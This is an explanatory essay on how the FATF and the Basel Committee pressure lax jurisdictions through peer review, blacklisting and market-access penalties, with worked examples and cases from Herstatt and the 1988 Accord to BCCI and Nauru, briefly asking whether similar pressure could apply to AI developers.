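# Grey-listing and peer pressure on laggards in anti-money-laundering and bank capital regimes, and whether they could work on AI developers

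## Why one weak jurisdiction endangers the others

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international minimum standards for banks, including how much of their own money they must have at stake. Neither body can make law, but both try to raise the standards of their weakest participants, because money crosses borders easily and trouble in one badly supervised jurisdiction (a country or territory with its own financial laws and supervisors) can spread to the rest.

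### The minimum rule

Many kinds of protection depend on the efforts of several parties, and economists class them by how those efforts combine. They usually assumed that the efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities, in which the protection everyone gets may equal the smallest contribution or the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates all three with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall's height varies, attackers come over the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

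Write s1 to sn for the safeguards of n participants and S for the protection they all end up with. The weakest-link rule is then

S = min(s1, ..., sn)

and a weakest-link risk is one whose size for everyone depends on the least careful participant. Nobody gains by exceeding the minimum, since the extra effort costs money and leaves S where it was. In Varian's model the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe the system can become. Adding participants tends to make matters worse, because a larger group is likelier to include someone for whom care is very expensive.

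The FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* says global safeguards are "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures". The FATF's president made the same point in IFC Review's *A united front* in 2025, and put the illicit money passing through the financial system at an estimated $2 trillion a year. Read literally, the claim means that stronger measures elsewhere cannot make up for the weakest jurisdiction.

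### A launderer's choice among five countries

Suppose a launderer can pass money through any of five countries. Four of them detect laundering with probability 0.6 and the fifth with probability 0.1. If the launderer knows the odds and can move money freely, the launderer will send all of it through the fifth country, where the chance of detection is 0.1. That chance would stay the same even if all four stronger countries hired more investigators and raised their detection rates to 0.9. An equal improvement in the fifth country, from 0.1 to 0.4, would quadruple it.

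| Detection rates in the five countries | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under a rule based on the sum or the average, the two improvements would be worth the same. If only the best performer counted, the fifth country's improvement would be the one that made no difference. Under the minimum rule, the fifth country determines the result until it reaches 0.6. Any further effort it makes is wasted too, because the other four are then the weakest.

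The example depends heavily on the assumption that launderers can move between countries freely. Money laundering almost always crosses borders, according to the FATF's *International cooperation against money laundering* (2025), and criminals exploit the gaps between national legal systems. But crossing a border requires fees, front companies and trusted helpers. Suppose that all the launderers start in the four stronger countries, have equal sums to launder and lose everything if detected. Using the fifth country costs half of them 20 per cent of the money and the other half 60 per cent. At home, each can expect to keep 40 per cent. Those with low costs can expect to keep 70 per cent in the fifth country (90 minus 20), so they move. The others could expect to keep only 30 per cent there, so they stay. The average chance of detection is now 0.35, well above the minimum of 0.1.

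With this cost in place, the strong countries can raise the average through their own efforts. It rises to 0.375 if all four raise their rates to 0.65. If they go past 0.7, however, the second group leaves too, and the average drops to 0.1. The fifth country still has the most influence, but it no longer has to match the others. Once its rate passes 0.4, nobody gains by moving there, and the average climbs to 0.6.

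Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call this softer pattern "weaker-link". The smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest somewhat less, and even the larger ones add a little. In one of their examples, one unit of effort by one of two players brings a benefit of 2. A second unit raises the benefit to 3 if it comes from the same player, and to 4 if it comes from the other. They regard the pure weakest-link case as uncommon among problems that countries share.

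Evidence from tax evasion supports this. During the financial crisis, the G20, a group of large economies, compelled tax havens to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that evaders responded by shifting deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country, rather than bringing the money home. An earlier version of the study adds that only a minority of evaders moved their deposits and that the relocation was modest. The example with moving costs would predict roughly this result, although the evaders who left their deposits in place may have done so because they saw little danger in the treaties.

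### Why bank capital fits less well

A bank's capital ratio is its own funds divided by its assets, with each asset weighted by risk. For example, a bank might have €10 million of own funds, €80 million of company loans weighted at 100 per cent and €40 million of mortgages weighted at 50 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets would be €100 million and its capital ratio would be 10 per cent. Shareholders would bear the first €10 million of losses, and anything more would fall on depositors, other lenders to the bank or taxpayers.

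A country that lets its banks hold little capital harms other countries in two ways. First, its banks can lend more for each euro shareholders put up, which helps them undercut foreign rivals and gives those rivals a reason to press their own supervisors for looser rules. Second, when one of these banks fails, the banks that lent to it, including foreign ones, lose money.

Neither effect follows the minimum rule. Suppose a bank with €2 million of own funds loses €6 million, and four foreign banks have lent it equal amounts. Its shareholders cannot cover €4 million of the loss, so each lender loses €1 million. Lenders with €10 million of own funds each would survive comfortably, but lenders with €500,000 each would fail. Strength elsewhere therefore helps a great deal, even if the weak bank gets no stronger. Launderers seek out the weakest country, whereas a bank's losses fall on whoever lent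 to it.

The case for a common floor on capital rests partly on fair competition. The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives financial stability as the committee's purpose, but also refers to a "level playing field" among internationally active banks. Pressure on a lax supervisor can protect the public from a crisis and also protect competitors' profits, and it is often hard to tell which motive is stronger.

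### Two bodies without legal force

The FATF lists 38 member jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India and most large European economies; it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members, as organisations. Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), member jurisdictions commit to carrying out its standards, called the Recommendations, and to undergoing mutual evaluation, a peer review of one country by experts from other countries and bodies. The *Mandate* is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FATF does not investigate individual cases or confiscate money.

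More than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to the FATF's Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF. Its members adopt the standards by consensus, which gives each of them a de facto veto, as U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, points out. Most members are high-income countries, and most of the jurisdictions committed to the standards, including many of the poorer ones, have no seat of their own.

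The Basel Committee is smaller and focuses more on its own members. Its *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. Russia's central bank has lost access to its meetings. Under its charter, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to put the standards into domestic rules by agreed dates and to let other members review the result. They may require more of their banks than the minimum.

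In both regimes, a standard binds a bank only after a national parliament or regulator has written it into domestic law. A government that fails to do so breaks a promise to its peers but does not violate a treaty, and no court can order it to comply.

### How pressure reaches a laggard

Pressure on a laggard, a participant whose safeguards fall below the agreed standard, has to work through something the laggard needs. For a small country this is often the ability to make payments abroad. Few banks have branches everywhere, so they rely on correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments through accounts at another. When an importer in a small country owes dollars to an American supplier, the importer's bank may instruct a New York bank, where it keeps a dollar account, to pay. The New York bank then handles money for someone it has never met and depends largely on the foreign bank's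 checks on its customers, so weak controls in the small country can let dirty money into New York. The New York bank can also close the account, and the small country's importers then have trouble paying foreign suppliers.

Instead of closing an account, a bank can apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on a customer or transaction that it regards as high-risk. It might ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval or watch the account more closely. According to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *FATF guide*, one FATF Recommendation deals with the risks of correspondent banking, and another calls for stricter measures on transactions involving countries with weak controls.

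Extra checks take staff time, and a bank that earns little from a country may prefer to leave it altogether. Withdrawing from a whole class of customers or countries is known as de-risking. The FATF does not ask for it. Its grey list is a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring that have agreed to fix named deficiencies, and its statement on that list (FATF, 2025) does not even call for enhanced due diligence. The FATF reserves stronger requests for its blacklist of high-risk jurisdictions. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the FATF continued to call for enhanced due diligence on Burma and for countermeasures, which are restrictions on dealings with a jurisdiction, against Iran and North Korea.

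Whether any of this changes a laggard's behaviour depends on a comparison. Let p be the probability that pressure follows if the laggard does nothing, L the loss that the pressure would cause, and C the net cost of complying. The laggard complies when

pL > C

Suppose that proper supervision would cost a small financial centre $40 million a year in supervisors' salaries and lost business from customers who came for the secrecy, and that losing its correspondent accounts would cost it $200 million. If its government puts the chance of losing them at 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million, and the government does nothing. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is $60 million, and reform is cheaper.

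The inequality also shows why the problem does not solve itself. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in protection tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. Participants gain less from leaving the work to others when their own neglect lowers everyone's protection, including their own. That result assumes that participants want the protection. A country that earns fees from incoming money may want little of it, and its C includes the fees it would give up.

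The relevant loss is the one the government expects, whether or not it would ever occur. The FATF similarly says that its public warnings press countries to fix deficiencies to keep their place in the global economy, and that the mere prospect of being named encourages swift improvement. This is the FATF's own account of its method, and it does not establish how large L really is.

A government may also be able to lower p for less than C, for instance by passing the required laws but not enforcing them. The FATF therefore judges technical compliance (whether the laws and powers exist) separately from effectiveness (whether they produce results). Other governments cannot comply in the short run because they lack trained staff, so raising L hurts the country without making anyone safer.

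Three tools act on p and L. Peer review makes others more likely to notice a deficiency. The FATF conducts mutual evaluations, and the Basel Committee has examined its members' rules since 2012 under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). Public listing turns a finding into a warning that any bank or investor can read. A market access penalty removes or restricts the right to do business in a market because safeguards at home are inadequate, as when a large financial centre refuses entry to banks from a badly supervised country. Only national authorities can impose this penalty, since neither the FATF nor the Basel Committee licenses banks.

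Tying penalties to a common standard has some theoretical support. In Varian's analysis of systems that fail at their weakest link, making a party pay for a failure only if it fell below a set level of care can produce the best level of effort, while making it pay however careful it has been does not in general do so. The set level also gives everyone the same target. Varian assumes courts that can compel payment, whereas the FATF and the Basel Committee have to rely on what banks, investors and other governments choose to do.

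AI developers may be in a similar position, since someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can go to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. Could an industry body or a group of states make pL exceed C for a developer whose safety practices lag?

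## 1974–1992: Bank capital rules and the threat of closed markets

International work on lax bank supervision began after the German authorities ordered the immediate liquidation of Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies, in 1974. *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) recounts that Herstatt closed without delivering dollars it had promised to other banks. The New York market in which banks lend to one another came to a standstill, and several other institutions almost collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. According to the Basel Committee, the Group of Ten industrial countries founded it at the end of that year, and it first met in February 1975.

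### Who watches a bank's foreign offices

The committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided the supervision of a bank's foreign offices between the bank's home supervisor and the host supervisor in the country where the office did business. According to GAO's *International Banking* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the home supervisor judged whether a branch was solvent, because a branch is legally part of its parent bank. The host supervisor had the main responsibility for the solvency of a subsidiary, which is a separate company under the host country's law. The host also checked whether branches and subsidiaries had enough ready cash.

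Every office now had a supervisor, but nobody had to look at the banking group as a whole. A group can appear sound in each country and still be insolvent, for instance if one unit counts a loan to another unit as an asset when it will never be repaid. The revised Concordat of 1983 therefore introduced consolidated supervision, in which the home supervisor monitors the risks and capital of the entire group. The revision also contained an early form of market access penalty. A host supervisor that thought a bank's home supervision inadequate was supposed to discourage, restrict or forbid the bank's operations in its country.

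The committee said only that it hoped supervisors would gradually accept the principles, and it did not commit to checking whether they had. It had kept even the 1975 text from the public for more than five years. A country with lax supervision had little reason to expect that others would notice, let alone act.

### The deal between Washington and London

Capital rules moved faster. In the early 1980s many developing countries struggled to repay their bank loans, and supervisors feared that banks had too little capital to absorb the losses. In January 1986 the three American federal regulators proposed to tie each bank's required capital to the riskiness of its assets. Several other industrial countries already weighted assets by risk in some form, but American banks protested that a rule imposed only by the United States would disadvantage them against foreign rivals and American non-bank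 financial firms. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials and bankers, reports that the regulators concluded the reform was politically feasible only if similar international measures accompanied it.

The Basel Committee's earlier work on capital had made little progress, so the Americans turned to the Bank of England. The Bank was willing to cooperate because Japanese banks with little capital were taking business from banks in London too, and because it objected to a capital standard emerging in the European Community. William Taylor of the Federal Reserve and Brian Quinn of the Bank of England began negotiating in the autumn of 1986. Each side counted some instruments as capital that the other rejected. The negotiators put these in a class of "limited capital", which a bank could count only up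 to the amount of its undisputed capital. In January 1987 the two countries announced their agreement and appealed to others to join.

The appeal carried an implied threat. Japanese banks accounted for more than a third of international lending and included seven of the world's ten largest banks, but they needed access to New York and London. Tamura reports that they saw the proposal as a real threat of exclusion from both markets, which would have been disastrous for their foreign business. The loss from exclusion (L) was so large that even a modest probability of it (p) would have made the expected loss (pL) greater than the cost of compliance (C).

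Japan still had bargaining power. Its banks owned large holdings of company shares that were worth far more than they had paid for them, and they wanted 70 per cent of these unrealised gains to count as capital. American and British negotiators replied that share prices were too volatile. In June 1987 Japan's Ministry of Finance pointed out to a visiting American delegation that the US–UK formula made Japanese banks look weakest and British banks strongest, even though the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to nine Japanese banks and had downgraded many of the large American ones. The Americans accepted that some of the gains could count, and in September the three countries settled on 45 per cent, roughly what a Japanese bank would have kept after tax if it had sold the shares.

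Continental Europe had less reason to fear a capital rule itself. In April 1987 the Basel Committee decided, over Japan's objection, to work from the US–UK proposal. The German supervisors worried in the talks that the definition of capital might become too loose. But the continental countries lost the chance to settle a European standard first. By 1994, according to GAO, every European Community country had introduced the resulting accord or was working on it.

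### How a bank reached 8 per cent

The committee agreed the Basel Capital Accord in July 1988, which required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, meaning money from shareholders and retained profits. The rest could be supplementary capital, which included some subordinated debt (borrowing that ranks behind a bank's other debts if it fails) and 45 per cent of unrealised gains on shares. Peter Cooke, then the committee's chair, said the 8 per cent figure came "by the seat of the pants". The figure was close to what relatively well-capitalised banks already held.

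Take an imaginary Japanese bank with assets of ¥63 trillion.

| Asset | Amount (¥ trillion) | Risk weight | Weighted amount (¥ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in other rich countries | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Loans to companies | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Company shares, at purchase price | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Total | 63 | | 40 |

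The bank needs capital of ¥3.2 trillion, which is 8 per cent of ¥40 trillion. Suppose it has ¥1.8 trillion of core capital and ¥0.5 trillion of subordinated debt. The shares it bought for ¥3 trillion are now worth ¥5 trillion, and 45 per cent of the ¥2 trillion gain, or ¥0.9 trillion, also counts as capital. The total is ¥3.2 trillion, so the bank just meets the requirement.

If share prices then fall by 20 per cent, the shares are worth ¥4 trillion and the gain halves. Only ¥0.45 trillion of that gain now counts as capital, so the bank's capital drops to ¥2.75 trillion and its ratio to 6.9 per cent. To get back to 8 per cent, the bank must either raise ¥0.45 trillion of new capital or cut its company loans by about ¥5.6 trillion, almost a fifth of the total.

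Something similar happened to the real banks. The Nikkei index of Tokyo share prices was almost 39,000 at the end of 1989, but stayed around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. Tamura cites a 1991 estimate by the investment bank Salomon Brothers that Japan's large city banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.4 per cent with the index at 24,500, and 7.4 per cent with it at 18,500. The concession Japan had fought for made its banks' compliance depend on share prices.

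### Coercion or common interest?

Political scientists disagree about why Japan and the others went along. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) argues that the American proposal came from domestic politics rather than a failure of international markets. American politicians wanted safer banks, American banks did not want to bear the cost alone, and an international rule would shift some of it to their Japanese competitors. A country in Japan's position would normally refuse and keep its existing rules. Oatley and Nabors hold that agreement came only after the United States used its financial market power to remove that option.

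Ethan Kapstein's account, on which Tamura builds, also has the United States and Britain leading, but it starts from a dilemma facing regulators everywhere. More capital makes banks safer, but a country that demands it alone makes its banks less competitive. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, likewise treats the two countries as dominant, and distinguishes political pressure from market pressure. Market pressure can work without a government threat. If lenders take 8 per cent as a sign of soundness, a bank that falls short may have to pay more to borrow.

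GAO put more weight on common interest. Supervisors in all the main countries worried about falling bank capital, and each knew that acting alone might only drive business to countries with looser rules. On this account, coordination is enough, because each country is willing to raise its standard if the others do the same.

Coercion alone does not explain Japan's conduct. The Ministry of Finance wanted its banks to hold more capital, and they were not meeting a guideline it had issued in 1986. During the Basel talks it warned them that the outcome might be severe, and selectively leaked information to encourage them to prepare. They raised about ¥10 trillion by issuing shares between 1987 and 1989, although their lending grew just as fast. Quillin, who studied how Japan implemented the accord, adds that Japanese proposals shaped the final text and that financial markets saw the result as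 a victory for Japanese banks. That reaction suggests investors did not expect a large transfer to American rivals.

Common interest would not have been enough by itself either. The ministry had shared the concern about capital for years without getting its banks to act on it. In 1987, the banks also had to fear for their place in New York and London. The outside threat seems to have worked largely by strengthening Japanese officials who already wanted stricter rules. Tamura reads the negotiations the same way, though he finds that the officials' advantage faded once they had to put the accord into practice.

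### Japan's cosmetic compliance

In 1992 Japan wrote capital requirements into its banking law for the first time, and it formally complied with the accord through most of the following decade. But Chey (2006), in *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, calls its compliance "consistently cosmetic", meaning that the authorities helped banks meet the explicit rules while allowing them to defeat the rules' purpose. He contrasts this with comprehensive compliance, which also serves that purpose. The distinction resembles the FATF's between technical compliance and effectiveness.

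According to a summary of Chey's later book, *New book on the Basel Capital Accord and Japan* (2013), the main technique was forbearance, in which the supervisor lets a bank avoid recognising losses, so its reported ratio stays up while the real one falls. If the imaginary bank, as it stood before the fall in share prices, admits that ¥1 trillion of its company loans will never be repaid, its core capital falls from ¥1.8 trillion to ¥0.8 trillion. Supplementary capital counts only up to the amount of core capital, so total capital is now ¥1.6 trillion against risk-weighted assets of ¥39 trillion, a ratio of 4.1 per cent. If the supervisor lets the bank keep the loans on its books at full value, it can go on reporting 8 per cent.

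Japan's regulators also changed the accounting rules for banks' shareholdings when some major banks began to fall short, which raised reported ratios without adding capital. Later the banks relied on deferred tax assets, the tax savings they expected from setting past losses against future profits. These savings are worth nothing to a bank that never returns to profit. *Accounting for deferred tax in Japanese banks* found that, without them, none of the country's five major banking groups would have been allowed to operate internationally between 2002 and 2004. The prospect of losing foreign business was still a strong incentive, but banks and regulators responded partly with creative accounting.

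Chey compared compliance with the accord in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. Pressure from other countries and from markets helped to secure formal compliance in all three, but was not effective in securing comprehensive compliance, which required domestic enforcement. Comprehensive compliance was high only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in South Korea from the late 1990s. In *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (2007), Chey also disputes that market forces explain why South Korea and Taiwan converged on the accord, which neither had helped to write.

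The accord did affect how Japanese banks behaved. *The Effect of the Basel Accord on Bank Lending in Japan*, which examined bank balance sheets for the fiscal years 1982 to 1999, found that the growth of an international bank's lending depended more closely on its capital under the 8 per cent rule than before. The reported ratio therefore constrained banks even though it overstated their strength. A foreign supervisor could easily check that ratio, but would have needed to see thousands of loan files to judge whether it was accurate.

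### BCCI and the American entry test

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exposed a different weakness: a bank could arrange its affairs so that no supervisor could see all of them. BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg, two main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and branches in more than 70 countries. It could move transactions from one unit's accounts to another's abroad, where examiners and auditors could not reach them.

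Under the Concordat, Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for the whole BCCI group, but 98 per cent of the group's activities took place outside its jurisdiction. In 1985 it told the other regulators that it could not supervise the group. It suggested that BCCI incorporate separately in Britain so that the Bank of England could take the lead, but no supervisor was prepared to take that role. From 1988 a "college" of regulators met to share information instead. In July 1991 authorities around the world seized the bank.

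New York State had turned BCCI away by 1976 because the bank lacked a suitable main regulator, but this did not keep it out of the country. In 1991 the Federal Reserve charged that BCCI had used secret arrangements to acquire an American bank illegally. Congress was also worried about the Atlanta office of Italy's Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, which had allegedly provided as much as $4 billion in unauthorised financing to Iraq. Italy was a founding member of the Basel Committee, so a seat on the committee did not guarantee adequate supervision.

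Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of December 1991. Under the Act, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch, and the Federal Reserve may not give it unless the bank is subject to comprehensive supervision on a consolidated basis by its home country. The Federal Reserve's rules explain the test. The home supervisor must receive enough information about the bank's worldwide operations to assess its overall financial condition and its compliance with the law. Five indicators guide the decision, though none is compulsory in itself:

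- whether the supervisor makes sure that the bank has adequate procedures for controlling its activities worldwide;
- whether it obtains information on foreign offices and subsidiaries, for example through examinations or audits;
- whether it obtains information on the bank's dealings with affiliated companies;
- whether it receives financial reports that cover the whole group;
- whether it evaluates capital and risk for the whole group.

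Luxembourg's supervision of BCCI could hardly have passed this test. The Act also allowed the Federal Reserve to close existing state-licensed offices of banks that failed it, and to recommend closing federally licensed ones. Foreign banks had a lot to lose, since they held about $867 billion of assets in the United States at the end of 1992, 22 per cent of the country's banking assets. Because the Act penalises a bank for its government's shortcomings, the bank has a reason to lobby at home for better supervision. GAO noted, however, that the Act was not intended to improve supervision worldwide.

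### The minimum standards of 1992

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned the same idea into an international rule. Under these standards, every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision. Both the home and the host supervisor should consent before a bank opens an office abroad, and home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices. A host that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

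The committee's 1992 standards were softer than the American rules. Under the 1991 Act as it then stood, the Federal Reserve had to reject a country's banks if their home supervisor did not yet collect worldwide accounts, even if it had begun to set up a system for doing so. The committee's standards gave credit to a supervisor that was "actively working" towards compliance. Even if the supervisor was making no effort, a host country could still admit the bank under restrictions, provided that the host supervised the bank's local offices itself. This gave countries time to change their laws, but it also let laggards promise reform and delay it.

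Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the pressure to fall mainly on small jurisdictions. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards would not significantly improve regulation, because they were hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use. Supervisors did have problems applying the standards, and the Basel Committee and offshore supervisors set up a joint working group to deal with them, which led to the Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996).

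Host supervisors often knew little about the foreign supervisors they had to judge. GAO recommended voluntary peer reviews and a shared store of information on national practices. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, worried that formal reviews would endanger confidentiality and the committee's cooperative relations. A committee official thought that a "black list" of banks with unacceptable management or supervision would be too difficult and controversial. Officials told GAO that supervisors had agreed to limit the expansion of at least one "other BCCI", which they did not name. Supervisors cited the FATF, which was already sending teams of experts to assess its members, as an example of peer review that worked.

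## 1989–2006: The FATF turns from peer review to a blacklist

The peer review that bank supervisors admired was only a few years old. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, set up the FATF at their Paris summit to find out what governments were doing about drug money and what more they could do. Its mandate was for one year. The European Commission and eight more countries joined, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria, all known for bank secrecy. Governments kept renewing the mandate, but the secretariat stayed small, at about 15 people.

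### Learning before enforcing

At first the founders had little to enforce. The United States had made money laundering a federal crime only in 1986 (Zagaris 2004, *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financial Enforcement Regimes*), and several other founding members had no such offence. Nobody knew which controls worked. Countries with strict bank secrecy would have hesitated to join a body that could punish them. According to the political scientist Mark Nance, the archival record shows that members explicitly rejected blacklists.

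In 1990 FATF members agreed on the Forty Recommendations instead. Under these, countries were to make laundering drug money a crime, and their banks were to identify customers, keep records for at least five years and refuse anonymous accounts. Members disagreed about whether banks should have to report suspicious transactions or merely be allowed to, so each country could decide for itself. A revision in 1996 made reporting compulsory and extended the standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes.

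Members checked one another in two ways. Each year every government filled in a standard questionnaire about its own laws, and the FATF compiled the answers to show which members had not yet adopted which measures. This self-assessment took little effort, but it relied on governments to answer honestly. In a mutual evaluation, three or four legal, financial and police experts from other members visited a country, questioned officials and bankers, and wrote a report, which the country's delegates had to defend before the full membership. The FATF published only a summary. The experts took home what they had learned, and their own countries were evaluated later. At separate meetings, police and regulators compared new laundering methods.

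### Threats against Turkey, Austria and the Seychelles

If a member failed to act, the FATF could demand progress reports, then send a letter or a delegation to its government, then warn the world's banks to take special care with the country and, finally, suspend its membership.

Turkey had joined the FATF in 1991 but still had no law against money laundering five years later. The FATF issued a public warning in September 1996, and the Turkish parliament passed a law in November.

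Austrian banks let customers open savings books without giving a name, and anyone who held a book and knew its password could withdraw the money. The books were popular, and Austria still allowed them after a decade of FATF membership. In February 2000 the FATF announced that it would suspend Austria in June unless the government committed to abolishing them. Parliament passed the legislation before the deadline. Banks stopped opening anonymous books that November, and from mid-2002 holders of existing ones had to identify themselves to use them.

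The Seychelles was not an FATF member, so the FATF could not threaten its membership. The country's Economic Development Act offered anyone who invested $10 million or more immunity from prosecution and protection against the seizure of assets, unless the investor committed certain serious crimes in the Seychelles. The FATF condemned the law in February 1996. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, then advised American banks to apply enhanced scrutiny to all transactions into or out of the islands. The FATF withdrew its warning only in October 2000, after the Seychelles had repealed the law (Zagaris 2000, *FATF Removes Warnings Against Seychelles*). Pressure on the Seychelles had therefore taken more than four years to work, compared with about two months for Turkey and four for Austria.

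### Twenty-five criteria and 47 reviews

By then the FATF had built a general procedure for outsiders, the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories exercise. In February 2000 it published 25 criteria for recognising a jurisdiction that obstructed the fight against money laundering. They fell into four groups:

- gaps in financial regulation, such as anonymous accounts, bank licences issued without checks on the owners, or no duty to report suspicious transactions;
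- gaps in other laws, especially company registers that did not show who really owned a company;
- obstacles to international cooperation, such as secrecy rules that kept information from foreign investigators;
- a lack of money, trained staff or a central unit to analyse reports from banks.

According to the FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, members chose which jurisdictions to review based on their own experience with them. Four regional groups of officials, all from member governments, collected each jurisdiction's laws, compared them with the criteria and drafted a report. The jurisdiction could comment in writing and argue its case in face-to-face meetings, but it had no vote when the FATF's members adopted the final version.

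The FATF published the first list on 22 June 2000. It named the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Dominica, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Panama, the Philippines, Russia, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Summers (2000), in *Statement by Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Regarding FATF Announcement*, called it a "landmark step" against safe havens for criminals. Sixteen days later the G-7 Finance Ministers (2000) announced that they were telling their countries' banks to scrutinise transactions involving these 15 jurisdictions more closely.

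By October, seven of the 15 listed jurisdictions had already passed new laws, and five more were drafting them or had promised to, according to the OECD Observer's *"Name and Shame" Can Work for Money Laundering* (2000). The FATF still called it premature to remove anyone. The FATF (2001) explained that it would consider removals only once the necessary laws were in force, and that it would also look for signs that authorities were using them, such as reports of suspicious transactions, bank inspections and criminal investigations. This was a harder test than the Basel Committee's 1992 standards, under which work in progress counted.

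| Round of reviews | Jurisdictions reviewed | Jurisdictions listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 29 | 15 |
| 2001 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 47 | 23 |

The FATF took the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama off the list at its June 2001 meeting, after a year. It also gave Nauru, the Philippines and Russia until the end of September to pass significant legislation or face countermeasures. All three passed laws in time. But the Philippine law required banks to report only transactions above 4 million pesos, and the country cut the threshold to 500,000 in 2003, after the FATF threatened it again.

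The FATF could also call for countermeasures in stages. It could first ask members to make their banks check the identity of customers from a listed jurisdiction more strictly, to require more reports on transactions, and to consider the listing when a bank from the jurisdiction applied to open an office. If these measures failed, members could restrict or prohibit financial transactions with the jurisdiction. The FATF called for countermeasures against only three of the 23 listed jurisdictions: Nauru in December 2001, Ukraine in December 2002 and Myanmar in November 2003. Myanmar was also the last to leave the list, in October 2006.

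### Section 311: an American market access penalty

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. Zagaris explains that the Act required American financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence to foreign correspondent accounts and to transactions with non-cooperative countries. Although the FATF had no legal force, its listings now had legal consequences in the United States.

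Section 311 of the Act goes further and does not depend on the FATF. The Treasury may declare a foreign country, a bank, a type of account or a class of transactions to be of "primary money laundering concern". For a country, it considers evidence of organised crime or corruption, the quality of bank supervision, the size of the offshore business relative to the economy, and whether credible international bodies regard the country as a haven. It may impose any of five special measures. Four make American banks keep records or collect information, for example on who owns an account or who uses a correspondent account. The fifth restricts or forbids correspondent accounts for the country's banks.

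The fifth measure, which the Treasury can impose without any other government's consent, reaches banks that the 1991 entry test could not. The Federal Reserve can refuse a branch only to a bank that applies for one, whereas nearly every bank that handles dollars depends on a correspondent account in the United States, either its own or another foreign bank's. A foreign bank with such an account may also stop doing business with a country under section 311 to protect its own access.

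### Nauru's 400 banks

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants, had grown rich on phosphate and was running out of it. It sold bank licences to foreigners, and some 400 banks were registered there. Most were shell banks, which have no staff or premises in the country that licenses them. An owner in Moscow could open an account for his shell bank at a genuine bank in Europe and send dollars through the European bank's account in New York. The New York bank would see a payment from a reputable European customer, while the only record in Nauru might be a registration file. A senior official of Russia's central bank claimed that $70 billion had left Russia for banks registered in Nauru in 1998.

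| Date | FATF | Pressure from others | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | | Several large banks stop dollar payments involving Nauru | |
| June–July 2000 | Lists Nauru | G7 governments warn their banks | |
| August 2001 | | | Passes a law against money laundering |
| December 2001 | Calls for countermeasures | American ban on accounts for shell banks takes effect | |
| December 2002 | | Treasury names Nauru under section 311 | |
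| March–April 2003 | | Treasury proposes to bar all of Nauru's banks from American correspondent accounts | President agrees in Washington to end offshore banking |
| October 2004 | Ends countermeasures | | Has abolished its shell banks |
| October 2005 | Removes Nauru from the list | | |

Nauru probably passed the law of August 2001 because of the listing and the FATF's deadline, since it did so a month before the deadline ran out. The law let the shell banks stay in business. FATF countermeasures and the American ban on shell-bank accounts were then both in force for more than a year, and Nauru still did not agree to close the banks. It agreed about three months after the Treasury invoked section 311.

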